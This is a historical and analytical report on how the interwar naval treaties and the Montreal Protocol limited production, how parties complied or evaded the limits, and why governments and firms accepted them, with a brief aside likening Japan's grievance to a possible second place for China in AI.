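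Japan planned to use submarines and heavy cruisers to make up for having fewer battleships than the United States. In the mid-1920s, Rear-Admiral Suetsugu Nobumasa worked out a plan for large, fast submarines to attack the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific. The naval staff later gave heavy cruisers a similar task. If such attacks sank one American battleship in seven before the main battle, a Japanese fleet that began at 60 per cent of American strength would reach 70 per cent.

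Japan's navy also used training to offset the ratio. Kato Kanji, who took command of the main fleet in December 1926, ordered relentless night exercises. On a moonless night in August 1927, four warships collided, causing 120 casualties.

The United States and Japan also refitted their remaining battleships extensively, while Britain lagged behind. By the early 1930s, many American officers thought their battle fleet was better than Britain's, even though the two had equal tonnage.

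### Geneva, 1927

President Calvin Coolidge called a second conference, at Geneva in June 1927, to limit the smaller ships. France and Italy stayed away. The American delegates wanted to apply the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, with up to 300,000 tons each for the United States and Britain. Britain wanted about 70 cruisers totalling some 560,000 tons, many of them smaller and cheaper. The two countries could not agree, and the conference ended in August without a treaty.

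Japan's own quarrel over the ratio hardly became public. Its delegates had drafted a compromise with the British that gave Japan 65 per cent in cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, or 68.7 per cent overall. The navy's leaders in Tokyo rejected it because it was 1.3 points short of 70 per cent. Asada suggests that only the dispute between Britain and the United States prevented a clash between the Japanese government and its navy.

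### London, 1930

The clash came at the next conference. By then, President Herbert Hoover and Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, had settled their countries' cruiser dispute, and the 1929 stock market crash had given governments another reason to save. Japan's navy demanded 70 per cent of American tonnage in the smaller ships as a whole, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers and 78,000 tons of submarines.

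| London treaty limit, in tons | United States | Japan | Japan's share of the US limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 367,050 | 70% |

The total of 69.75 per cent almost met Japan's first demand. The United States also promised to delay three heavy cruisers, which would keep Japan slightly above 70 per cent in that class until 1936. But Japan would have a third fewer submarines than it wanted, and its strategy relied on submarines and heavy cruisers to wear down the American fleet. Kato Kanji, now chief of the naval staff, compared the offer to a pie crust without a filling.

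Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted it anyway. He wanted to cut spending and stay on good terms with Britain and the United States, and Emperor Hirohito had urged him to conclude the treaty. The decision split the navy and led to a constitutional dispute over who controlled the size of the fleet. In November 1930 an assassin fatally wounded Hamaguchi.

The London treaty extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936, with an exception for France and Italy, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The extension postponed the orders that British armour makers had expected in 1931. The treaty also set tonnage limits for smaller ships, which closed much of the gap in the Washington limits. But it exempted warships of up to 600 tons, and Japan soon designed torpedo boats to use that exemption. France and Italy could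 not settle their rivalry and stayed outside these tonnage limits.

### Japan ends the treaty

In February 1923, Japan declared in a new defence policy that war with the United States was inevitable. Kato Tomosaburo died that August, and no later navy minister had his authority. Officers who supported the limits still held many senior posts in the 1920s, and in 1928 a naval committee found the Washington treaty advantageous on the whole because it limited richer rivals that could outbuild Japan. After the London treaty, opponents of the limits prevailed, and Osumi Mineo, navy minister from 1933 to 1936, forced several of the ablest supporters into retirement.

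Opponents described the ratio as an insult as well as a danger, which made it hard to defend at home. A permanent second place in AI might be hard to defend in China for the same reason. *Return to great power competition* recounts that the Navy Ministry campaigned publicly against the limits from mid-1933. When the government decided to end the treaty, naval officers sent the news by wireless to squadrons and bases, and the Waikato Times reported "great rejoicings" (*Washington Treaty*, 1934).

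Japan gave formal notice to end the treaty on 29 December 1934. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* explained that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Hull (1934) replied for the United States that countries with different defensive needs could be equally secure without equal fleets. After the two years' notice, the treaty expired on 31 December 1936, the date given in Papers Past's *Naval Treaty* when it reported the notice. By then Japan had also walked out of another naval conference in London.

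Fatton (2017) argues in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* that leaving made sense for the navy. Its duty was to oppose limits that endangered the country's security, and by the mid-1930s it believed the treaty limits did. Fatton blames a political system that let the navy impose this view on a government that should have put diplomacy first. Takahashi, by then finance minister, resisted higher military spending until rebel soldiers murdered him in February 1936. Leaving allowed Japan to build the Yamato class, the most powerful battleships in the world, but it also allowed a much richer rival to build as many ships as it liked.

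### Would tight budgets have stopped the ships anyway?

Bruce Berkowitz argues in *Calculated Risks*, a study of arms control, that the treaty may have been irrelevant because voters would not have paid for an arms race. Some evidence from all three countries supports this. Kato Tomosaburo knew that Japan could not afford his programme, Hughes doubted that Congress would pay for bases, and British ministers were already looking for cuts.

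Maurer replies that agreement was far from certain. Lloyd George had failed to get a naval deal with the United States in 1919, and he thought so little of the conference's chances that he did not attend. Most governments expected any treaty to let the United States finish its 1916 programme, with Britain building eight to twelve new ships in response. Japan considered smaller versions of the eight-eight programme. A managed build-up therefore seemed more likely than deep cuts.

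The orders and spending are better evidence than these expectations, which do not prove that parliaments would have paid for every ship. Britain ordered its four battlecruisers while it was cutting government spending, and American yards kept building until the conference ended. Without a treaty, tight budgets would probably have slowed the race and led governments to cancel some ships. They would have been much less likely to make three rivals stop together, because each government's willingness to save depended on what the others did.

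### Did the treaty weaken the democracies?

The opposite criticism is that the treaty worked too well. The historian Correlli Barnett calls the conference one of the great catastrophes of English history, and argues that Britain should have renewed its alliance with Japan and built more ships. Goldstein and Maurer partly agree, saying in their introduction that the limits kept Britain and the United States from rearming quickly enough in the 1930s.

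Maurer questions whether twelve new capital ships and a renewed alliance would have made Britain safer. The ships would have set off more American and Japanese building, and the alliance would have antagonised the United States, whose help Britain later needed. Extra battleships would probably not have given much protection against the attack that came, because Japanese aircraft mainly targeted battleships at the start of the Pacific war.

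Slow rearmament also had causes other than the treaty. American naval planners found it easier to adapt to the limits than to a Congress that neglected the fleet. Somogyi and Blanton note that both navies were slow to build aircraft carriers even after Japan had left. Britain was also short of money, materials and skilled workers, though the treaty was partly responsible for the shortage of workers. The treaty can therefore be blamed more for the loss of industrial capacity than for the number of battleships, and a government could have reduced that loss by spending more of the money the treaty saved on keeping the workforce together.

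## How did the Montreal Protocol freeze and phase down production?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the yearly production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It first froze production at the 1986 level, starting in July 1989. Industrial countries then had to end almost all production of the main chemicals for their own use by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010. Countries mostly complied, but factories in eastern China probably went on making one of the banned gases for years before scientists traced it.

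### What CFCs did

Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact. Strong sunlight there breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Stratospheric ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer and damage crops.

The gases also last a long time. Natural processes remove only about 2 per cent of the CFC-11 in the air each year, according to the Associated Press (2018), and the chemical stays there for about 50 years. Even after a complete ban, the gases therefore take decades to clear.

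### How the treaty counts a chemical

A few factories made CFCs and millions of appliances leaked them, so output was much easier to count than emissions. The protocol limits two quantities, which the consolidated text in *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* defines as follows:

Production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock

Consumption = production + imports − exports

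Feedstock is raw material that a factory turns entirely into another chemical. The original text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), subtracted only the amount destroyed from production. The parties later added the deduction for feedstock. Recycled chemicals do not count as production either.

The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, whether or not anyone uses the chemicals. A country that makes 500 tonnes, imports 100 and exports 200 has a consumption of 400 tonnes, even if its firms store half of that amount. Chemicals inside a finished product do not count, so a country can import refrigerators without raising its consumption.

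The treaty needs limits on both production and consumption. If it limited only production, a country without factories could import as much as it liked. A limit on consumption alone would let a producer keep expanding its output by exporting the extra.

Each chemical also has a weight, its ozone-depleting potential, which measures the damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-11 has a weight of 1 and CFC-115 a weight of 0.6. A country that makes 700 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 tonnes of CFC-115 therefore produces 700 + 300 = 1,000 weighted tonnes.

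The treaty limits the total for each group of chemicals, so this country could give up 60 tonnes of CFC-11 and make 100 more tonnes of CFC-115. Firms could drop the easy uses first and keep the most valuable ones longest. They could not use cuts in CFCs to make more halons, the chemicals in some fire extinguishers, because halons are in a separate group with its own limit.

### From a freeze to a phase-out

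The 1987 schedule was mild. After the freeze, industrial countries had to cut CFCs by 20 per cent from July 1993 and by 50 per cent from July 1998. The parties could cancel the second cut by a two-thirds vote if the countries in favour accounted for two thirds of consumption.

Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, soon proposed ending CFC production by the end of the century, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Final Report* on an early working-group session. The Secretariat administers the treaty for the UN. In June 1990, a meeting in London replaced the old cuts with faster ones. These included a 50 per cent cut from 1995, which appears in a treaty text reproduced by the Marine Mammal Commission. In November 1992, a meeting in Copenhagen brought the dates forward again.

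| Limit for industrial countries from | 1987 schedule, % of 1986 level | 1992 schedule, % of 1986 level |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100 | 100 |
| July 1993 | 80 | 100 |
| January 1994 | 80 | 25 |
| January 1996 | 80 | 0 |
| July 1998 | 50 | 0 |

The 1992 schedule dropped the small cut of 1993, so it was slightly looser than the 1987 schedule for six months and far stricter after that. From 1994 to 2003, an industrial country with a baseline of 1,000 weighted tonnes could have made 6,350 weighted tonnes for its own use under the 1987 schedule, but only 500 under the 1992 schedule, all of it in the first two years.

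### Why the limits could tighten so quickly

The parties could change the dates within a few years because the treaty offers two ways to revise it. One of them, an *adjustment*, changes the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers. The parties must first seek consensus, but they can vote as a last resort. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. It normally takes effect six months after official notice.

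The London revision also changed the voting rule for adjustments. The 1987 text required two thirds of the votes, from countries that together accounted for at least half of total consumption, which favoured the large industrial users. An adjustment now needs two thirds of the votes and separate majorities among developing and industrial countries, so neither group can impose a stricter schedule on the other.

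An *amendment* is needed to add a new chemical or institution, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. The Copenhagen meeting used both methods. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), the faster CFC phase-out was an adjustment and bound all parties from 22 September 1993. The amendment, which added new chemicals, had not yet received the twenty ratifications it needed to take effect. The London amendment of 1990 had 65 ratifications after three years.

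By 2016, the parties had adopted adjustments at six meetings, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016). A government that joined in 1988 therefore accepted limits it could not foresee, so the cost of joining is hard to judge from the 1987 text alone. It was protected by a rule that changes had to follow scientific and technical assessments, which the parties commission at least every four years.

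### The grace period

To qualify for the grace period as an Article 5 party, a developing country had to consume less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person when it joined, or at some point before 1999. It had to stay below that level during the grace period, but within that limit it could increase its use while industrial countries cut theirs.

The first binding step for this group was the CFC freeze of 1 July 1999, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Nineteenth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1999). The Secretariat's *Annex A* table lists the later dates, which work out as follows for an Article 5 party with a baseline of 1,000 weighted tonnes.

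| From | Cut from baseline | Yearly limit, weighted tonnes | Total allowed in this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | None (freeze) | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| January 2005 | 50% | 500 | 1,000 |
| January 2007 | 85% | 150 | 450 |
| January 2010 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The country could produce 6,950 weighted tonnes between the freeze and the phase-out. Its grace period was nominally ten years, but its phase-out came fourteen years after the industrial countries' phase-out. The parties counted the ten years from the dates in the 1990 London schedule and did not apply the faster Copenhagen dates to developing countries.

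### The incentive to raise the baseline

Industrial countries signed in September 1987, after their baseline year had ended, so they could not raise their baselines by producing more. One exception allowed a country to add to its baseline the output of plants already under construction or under contract, if its laws had provided for them before 1987 and it finished them by the end of 1990.

The 1987 text set developing countries' baseline years as 1995 to 1997, more than seven years ahead. Suppose the country in the table had made an extra 200 weighted tonnes in each of those three years. Its baseline would have risen to 1,200, and its total allowance from 1999 onwards from 6,950 to 8,340. The 600 extra tonnes would have given it the right to make 1,390 more later.

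The ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person restrained some countries much more than others. A country of four million people could have a baseline of at most 1,200 tonnes, while a country of ten million could have up to 3,000 tonnes, three times what the country in the example was using. A higher baseline was useful only to a country that expected to want the extra CFCs, and fewer countries did as substitutes became cheaper. Some governments therefore had an incentive to raise their baselines, but this arithmetic is not evidence that they acted on it.

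### Flexibility for producers

Many developing countries had no CFC factories and needed to keep importing CFCs, so the treaty let industrial countries exceed their usual production limits to supply developing countries' "basic domestic needs". Under the 1987 schedule, the extra allowance was 10 per cent of the 1986 production level, rising to 15 per cent once the requirement to halve production took effect.

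This allowance continued after the 1996 phase-out, so factories in industrial countries could still make CFCs for developing countries, but not for ordinary use at home. The parties later tied the allowance to each producer's average output for this purpose from 1995 to 1997. They cut it to 80 per cent of that average in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005 and 15 per cent in 2007, and ended it in 2010. The last factories therefore had a shrinking legal market for fourteen years, which softened the loss for their owners.

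Countries can also transfer all or part of their production limits to one another, as long as their combined output stays within their combined limit. For example, if two countries each had a limit of 250 weighted tonnes in 1994, one could close its plant and the other could make all 500 tonnes, instead of both running factories far below capacity. The 1987 text allowed only transfers involving a country that had made less than 25,000 weighted tonnes in 1986, but the parties later opened them to everyone. Members of a regional bloc such as the European Union may also pool their consumption limits.

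The parties can also allow production to continue after a phase-out date for uses they agree are essential, such as CFC propellant for asthma inhalers. Because the parties decide this collectively, a government cannot declare its own industry's needs essential.

### The same design for HCFCs and HFCs

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a related family of gases that do much less damage to ozone, were one of the main substitutes for CFCs. To let firms switch to them, the parties set industrial countries' HCFC limits above existing use. From 1996, each country's limit was its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 2.8 per cent of its 1989 CFC consumption, both in weighted tonnes.

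A country that had consumed 1,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 20 of HCFCs would have had a limit of 48 weighted tonnes. HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, is weighted at only 0.055, so that limit would have allowed about 870 tonnes of the gas itself.

In 2007 the parties used an adjustment to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs. SARDC's *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures*, a table from a southern African research centre, lists the earlier dates. Industrial countries had been due to cut HCFCs by 65 per cent in 2010, and the adjustment raised this to 75 per cent. Their phase-out date stayed at 2020, with a small allowance until 2030 for servicing old cooling equipment.

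The change was larger for developing countries. They had expected a freeze in 2016 at the 2015 level and a phase-out in 2040. The new schedule froze HCFCs in 2013 at the average of 2009 and 2010, and set cuts of 10 per cent in 2015, 35 per cent in 2020 and 67.5 per cent in 2025. Phase-out comes in 2030, again with a servicing allowance for ten years. The parties chose the baseline years in September 2007, which gave countries only about fifteen months' notice before the first one began, compared with more than seven years for CFCs.

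Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the next generation of substitutes, do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, partly because the protocol had led firms to adopt them. That October the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to add HFCs to the treaty, weighting each gas by its warming effect.

Before the meeting, 41 parties had submitted four rival proposals, and governments had drawn up a table of the baseline years, freeze dates and first cuts that each preferred. The final deal sets different dates for three main groups, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

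| Group | HFC limits begin | Final cut from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Article 5 parties, group 1 | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| Article 5 parties, group 2 | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

Group 2, which includes India and the Gulf states, can therefore still increase its use. None of the three schedules reaches zero, because some uses, such as fire suppression in aircraft, have no fully satisfactory alternative yet.

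The treaty had not covered HFCs, so this change required an amendment. Ten years later, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified it. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their first targets. One year is too short to show that the decline will last, especially with demand for air conditioning growing fast.

### How far did the limits hold?

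The Ozone Secretariat announced after the parties' November 2026 meeting in Kigali that they have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Part of that reduction would have happened anyway as firms changed products, so the figure is a better measure of compliance than of the treaty's effect.

The Protocol also relies largely on data from governments. Each country reports its own production, imports and exports within nine months of the end of the year. These reports leave out whatever a government does not know about or chooses to hide.

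Smugglers exploited this gap in the 1990s. From 1996, industrial countries could no longer supply new CFCs for ordinary use at home, but their residents still owned cars and refrigerators that needed refilling. Factories elsewhere kept making the gas legally and cheaply. Trade in recycled CFCs was legal, so smugglers could label new gas as recycled. Around 2000, UNEP's director, Klaus Töpfer, listed illegal trade among the new threats to the ozone layer.

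The parties responded by requiring every country to license imports and exports from 2000. The rule covers used and recycled chemicals as well as new ones, which makes false labels easier to check. The parties also banned exports of recycled supplies, except for destruction, by any country still producing the chemical for ordinary domestic use after its phase-out date. Illegal trade continues, and in November 2026 the parties again discussed stronger measures against it but failed to agree on any.

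### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

Scientists detected the most serious known breach by measuring CFC-11 in the atmosphere. The atmosphere removes about 2 per cent of its CFC-11 each year, so scientists can calculate emissions from how slowly the concentration falls. Some emissions were normal even after the global phase-out in 2010, because old insulating foam still leaks the gas, but they should have declined gradually.

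Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had instead risen. According to later estimates, the world emitted about 13,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2018 than in 2008–2012. The remote stations that detected the increase measured the global total well, but their data revealed little about the source beyond suggesting that it was in eastern Asia.

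A second team looked for the source using stations closer to industry, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. The stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 when wind blew in from industrial areas, and these spikes grew after 2012. Four modelling groups then simulated the weather to find where the polluted air had come from.

The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* attributes an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year in CFC emissions to eastern China, mainly in or around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

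The team ruled out leaks from foam made before the ban because old buildings and refrigerators held far too little of the gas. A separate modelling study, *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*, also found that old stores could not account for the rise after 2012. New production was therefore the most likely explanation. Journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11.

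The source of the rest of the increase is less certain. The two stations detect emissions only from eastern China, the Korean peninsula and western Japan. Much of the world has no comparable coverage, so smaller increases elsewhere could have gone unnoticed.

Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed some illegal plants. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, between 2018 and 2019, and emissions in eastern China returned to their pre-2013 level. The timing suggests publicity and enforcement worked, though production in eastern China seems to have begun falling in 2017, before the first paper appeared. Most of the illegal gas probably remains in new foam and will leak out over decades.

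The ban held in the end, but scientists did not report the rise in CFC-11 emissions until about five years after it began, and they took another year to locate the main source. Air measurements revealed emissions that were missing from national reports, which was possible only because CFC-11 spreads around the world and lasts for decades.

Similar gaps remain. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that factories release more of the chemicals they use as feedstock than scientists expected, and the treaty's production limits exclude feedstock. Measured emissions of HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, still differ from what countries report. At the November 2026 meeting, the parties asked for more analysis of that difference but could not agree on how to set up monitoring stations in regions that lack them.

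## Why did governments and chemical firms accept the Montreal Protocol?

The United States pushed for the Montreal Protocol because its officials expected ozone loss to cause millions of skin cancer deaths, and replacing CFCs looked cheap by comparison. DuPont, the largest producer, began to support limits when it was making progress on substitutes. Developing countries had less to gain and wanted money before they would join. A ban on trade with non-members also made it costly to stay outside. Economists still disagree about how much of the early fall in CFCs the treaty caused.

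### The threat to the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland first warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. Scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer three years earlier, and by one estimate a 1 per cent loss would cause 7,000 more cases a year. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2007) reports that Americans quickly cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and that in 1978 the government banned CFCs in all but essential sprays.

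In 1985 a scientific paper reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent since 1957. By 1987 the "hole" was as large as the United States. The public could easily picture a hole in a protective shield, and skin cancer was a familiar disease that people connected with sunbathing.

Much was still uncertain when governments signed the Protocol in September 1987. A 1986 review by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization had predicted large ozone losses if CFC use kept growing. The Ozone Trends Panel analysed the worldwide trend in ozone and named CFCs as the main cause of the Antarctic hole, but it did not report until 1988. Its findings came too late to explain the signing, though they may help explain why the parties tightened the limits so soon afterwards.

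American officials also stressed a theory that ozone levels might suddenly collapse. They argued that because some CFCs last a century or more, waiting for proof would require even more expensive cuts later. Canada, New Zealand, Finland and Norway also wanted strict limits.

Britain, France and Italy had the same evidence and preferred to wait. CFC exports earned Britain a good deal of foreign exchange, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers. When the United States began to support international controls in 1983, it asked other countries to copy its existing ban on CFC aerosols, which would have imposed a new cost on Britain but not on the United States. Each government therefore weighed the threat against what its own industry would lose.

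### What the United States expected to gain

Within the Reagan administration, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted the treaty to require large cuts, and the White House budget office resisted them. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument. It found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far outweighed the cost of controls, using either the EPA's or the industry's estimate of that cost.

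The EPA's own figures, which Sunstein takes from Barrett, compared the treaty with the same cuts by the United States alone.

| Effect on the United States, $ billion in 1985 prices | Montreal Protocol | United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 |

The benefits were mainly to health. The EPA projected that without controls there would be more than five million additional deaths from skin cancer by 2165, and more than 25 million cases of cataracts. Halving CFC use would reduce these to about 200,000 deaths and two million cases.

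On these numbers, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, but the protection would not have lasted because other countries' use was growing. The EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 50 per cent by 2100 without controls, by 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and by 1.2 per cent under the treaty. Other countries' participation was worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States (the difference between the two benefit figures) and added nothing to its estimated costs. The United States therefore had good reason to press other countries to join and to help pay for their participation.

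The estimates were very rough. Sunstein also gives worldwide figures for 1987 to 2060, based on a 1997 Canadian study, of about $1.1 trillion in benefits and $235 billion in costs. The American benefit estimate is more than three times the world estimate, so the two must rest on different assumptions. The EPA counted deaths for another century and gave future benefits a relatively high value.

Sunstein adds that the EPA may have had an interest in making the agreement look good. Even so, the agency would have had to overstate the benefits by a factor of about 170 for the treaty to be a bad deal for the United States. The costs were also lower than expected, because firms found cheaper substitutes.

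### Which substitutes existed in 1987?

Substitutes for CFCs in spray cans were already on the market. Canada, Denmark, Japan, Norway and Sweden had followed the United States in banning CFC aerosols. *HFC Phasedown Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (Andersen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that countries with such bans found that the replacements cost less and satisfied customers. Often the same companies made them with the same workers. The parties' technical advisers later recommended starting with easy uses like spray cans and leaving the hardest until last.

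CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration. HCFC-22 was already a common refrigerant, but it could not simply replace CFCs in every machine, and the HFCs later used in new refrigerators and car air conditioners were still in development. Electronics firms, which used CFCs to clean components, also had to change their methods. After the treaty, several multinationals formed a cooperative that shared its know-how and allowed free use of patented techniques. They then required their suppliers abroad to stop using ozone-depleting chemicals, and in some cases paid for the change.

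In 1987, governments knew they could give up some uses cheaply, but they had to guess about the rest. The mild first schedule suited this uncertainty because it gave firms a reason to invest in substitutes, and the parties could tighten the limits as the results came in.

### Why DuPont changed its position

In the 1970s a senior DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the link between chlorine and ozone loss was "purely speculative". After public concern and regulation reduced the American market for CFCs, DuPont and other producers began looking for substitutes but continued to lobby against the strictest controls. In 1986 DuPont endorsed an international freeze, though it still maintained that CFCs posed no imminent danger. DuPont and other producers later promised to stop making them.

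Commercial interest is one likely reason. CFCs were not especially profitable, and American producers believed they could develop replacements better than their foreign competitors. Few customers would pay more for a new chemical while they could still buy cheap CFCs, so limits on CFCs would create the market that DuPont needed. Some Europeans suspected that American firms had already developed substitutes in secret.

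DuPont also wanted as many countries as possible to join, and warned that production might otherwise move to countries outside the treaty. A 1977 law let the EPA restrict CFCs without waiting for other governments. If DuPont expected strict American rules eventually, a treaty that also bound its foreign competitors was better for the company than rules that bound only American firms.

The chemical industry's gains were limited. Andersen and colleagues estimate that about 85 per cent of the replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals were something other than fluorocarbons, such as hydrocarbon propellants in spray cans. HFCs and similar chemicals, which DuPont could sell in place of CFCs, made up only about 15 per cent. Higher prices may have made up for some of the lost sales, but much of the old market went to other industries or disappeared.

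Public relations probably also mattered, especially after the discovery of the ozone hole. Sunstein concludes that the exact reasons for DuPont's change remain unclear. ICI changed its position later. By the time the parties agreed to a full phase-out in 1990, ICI also saw a chance to profit from substitutes, and the European Community was asking for a clear timetable.

### Why India and China held out

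India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had used more than 90 per cent of its CFCs. Their own use was low but growing. They saw no reason to give up cheap refrigeration to solve a problem that richer countries had caused.

Developing countries may also have expected smaller health benefits. Light-skinned people are much more likely to get skin cancer from sunlight, and skin cancer deaths dominated the American estimates. Andersen and colleagues answer that dark skin gives no protection against cataracts, which cause half of all blindness in low- and middle-income countries and only 5 per cent in richer ones. People who work outdoors, such as farmers and fishers, are also more exposed to sunlight. On this view, developing countries had plenty to gain from the treaty, although they could less easily afford it.

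The 1987 treaty gave developing countries a grace period but made only vague promises of money. The parties agreed in London in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, whose first budget was $240 million for 1991 to 1993. Sunstein concludes that developing countries needed side payments because they did not think the cuts were worth making at their own expense.

### How the Multilateral Fund works

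Industrial countries pay into the Fund roughly in proportion to their United Nations dues, and no country pays more than 22 per cent of the total. An Executive Committee with equal numbers of members from developing and industrial countries approves the projects. The treaty calls the extra costs that the Fund covers *incremental costs*.

Suppose a refrigerator factory in a developing country uses 50 tonnes of CFCs a year and foreign investors own a fifth of it. The sums below are invented to show how such a calculation can work.

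| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment and safety work | $900,000 |
| Less machinery it would have replaced anyway | −$150,000 |
| Extra cost of new chemicals for an agreed period | $100,000 |
| Less savings over the same period | −$50,000 |
| Incremental cost | $800,000 |
| Less the foreign-owned fifth | −$160,000 |
| Grant | $640,000 |

The grant is $12.80 per kilogram of annual CFC use that the factory eliminates. The committee sets thresholds for this figure in different industries, which discourages applicants from choosing needlessly expensive equipment. The deduction for foreign ownership prevents the Fund from subsidising ineligible investors.

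The grant does not depend on how much harm the gas would have done. If 50 tonnes of CFCs a year would have caused $10 million of damage, the factory would still receive $640,000. The Fund sets P in the acceptance condition close to the country's net loss, which is far less than the value of the avoided damage, so the donors keep most of the surplus. The country also gains, but mainly from a healthier ozone layer.

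By the committee's 97th meeting in December 2025, the Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). The average was about $420,000 per project, and 87 per cent of the projects were complete.

The Fund paid for only part of the transition. Some companies in developing countries paid their own costs rather than wait for a grant, and Andersen and colleagues report that developing countries gave up CFCs much faster than the treaty required. So some factories would probably have switched with less help, or switched later with none.

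### The dispute over funding for 2027 to 2029

The parties decide on new funding every three years. In May 2026, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which advises them, estimated what developing countries would need for the next period.

| Purpose, 2027–29 | Low estimate, $ million | High estimate, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-out of HCFCs | 451 | 573 |
| Phase-down of HFCs | 702 | 1,053 |
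| National ozone offices and other standard activities | 129 | 129 |
| Total | 1,282 | 1,755 |

The range for HFCs is wide partly because the experts tried two ways of spreading the spending over the next nine years and, in some calculations, used higher costs for small and medium-sized firms. By November they had lowered the total slightly, to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

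The parties then agreed on a budget of $695 million, which the Ozone Secretariat reported as $360 million in new contributions and $335 million left over from earlier funding. The total is just over half of the experts' revised low estimate. The new contributions are almost a third lower than in the previous three years, and the lowest since the Fund's first budget, even without allowing for inflation.

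EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that the Secretariat called the support adequate, but many delegates thought the amount did not match developing countries' growing needs. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, the United States argued repeatedly at the parties' 2025 meeting that the previous budget was too high and that the Fund's committee would probably approve little more than half of it. The large unspent sum partly supports this argument. Still, developing countries accepted HFC limits that continue into the 2040s, while donors promise money for only three years at a time.

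### The ban on trade with non-members

Article 4 of the treaty made it hard to profit from staying outside. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members. The 1987 text also barred developing-country members from exporting CFCs to non-members from 1993, and the London amendment extended this export ban to all countries that ratified it.

From 1993, the treaty also stopped members from subtracting exports to non-members when they calculated their consumption. If a country exported 200 tonnes to non-members and had a consumption of 400 tonnes under the old rule, its consumption under the new rule would be 600 tonnes. To keep exporting to non-members, it would have to supply less to its own users.

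The parties also drew up a list of goods containing CFCs, including refrigerators and car air conditioners, that members would stop importing from non-members. A non-member could escape the restrictions only by showing that it already met the treaty's limits. This exception made the ban easier to defend as environmental policy, since a country that observed the limits could keep its trade without joining.

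A developing country with no CFC factory would lose most of its suppliers if it stayed out of the Protocol. If it joined, it could keep buying CFCs during the grace period and apply to the Fund. A country with its own factories could stay out and still supply itself, but it would lose customers for its chemicals and for the appliances that contained them. This made the decision harder for India and China than for small importers.

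The pressure to join grew as more countries joined. Non-members could still trade with one another, but each new member left them with fewer suppliers and customers. DuPont had worried that factories would move to countries without limits, and the trade ban addressed this by preventing those factories from selling to members.

In *Why cooperate?*, Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) tested statistically whether countries' decisions to ratify depended on one another, and rejected the idea that free riding (letting others bear the cost) drove those decisions. This is consistent with Article 4's trade restrictions having worked as intended, but the restrictions and the Fund arrived within a few years of each other, so it is difficult to tell how many countries would have joined for only one of them.

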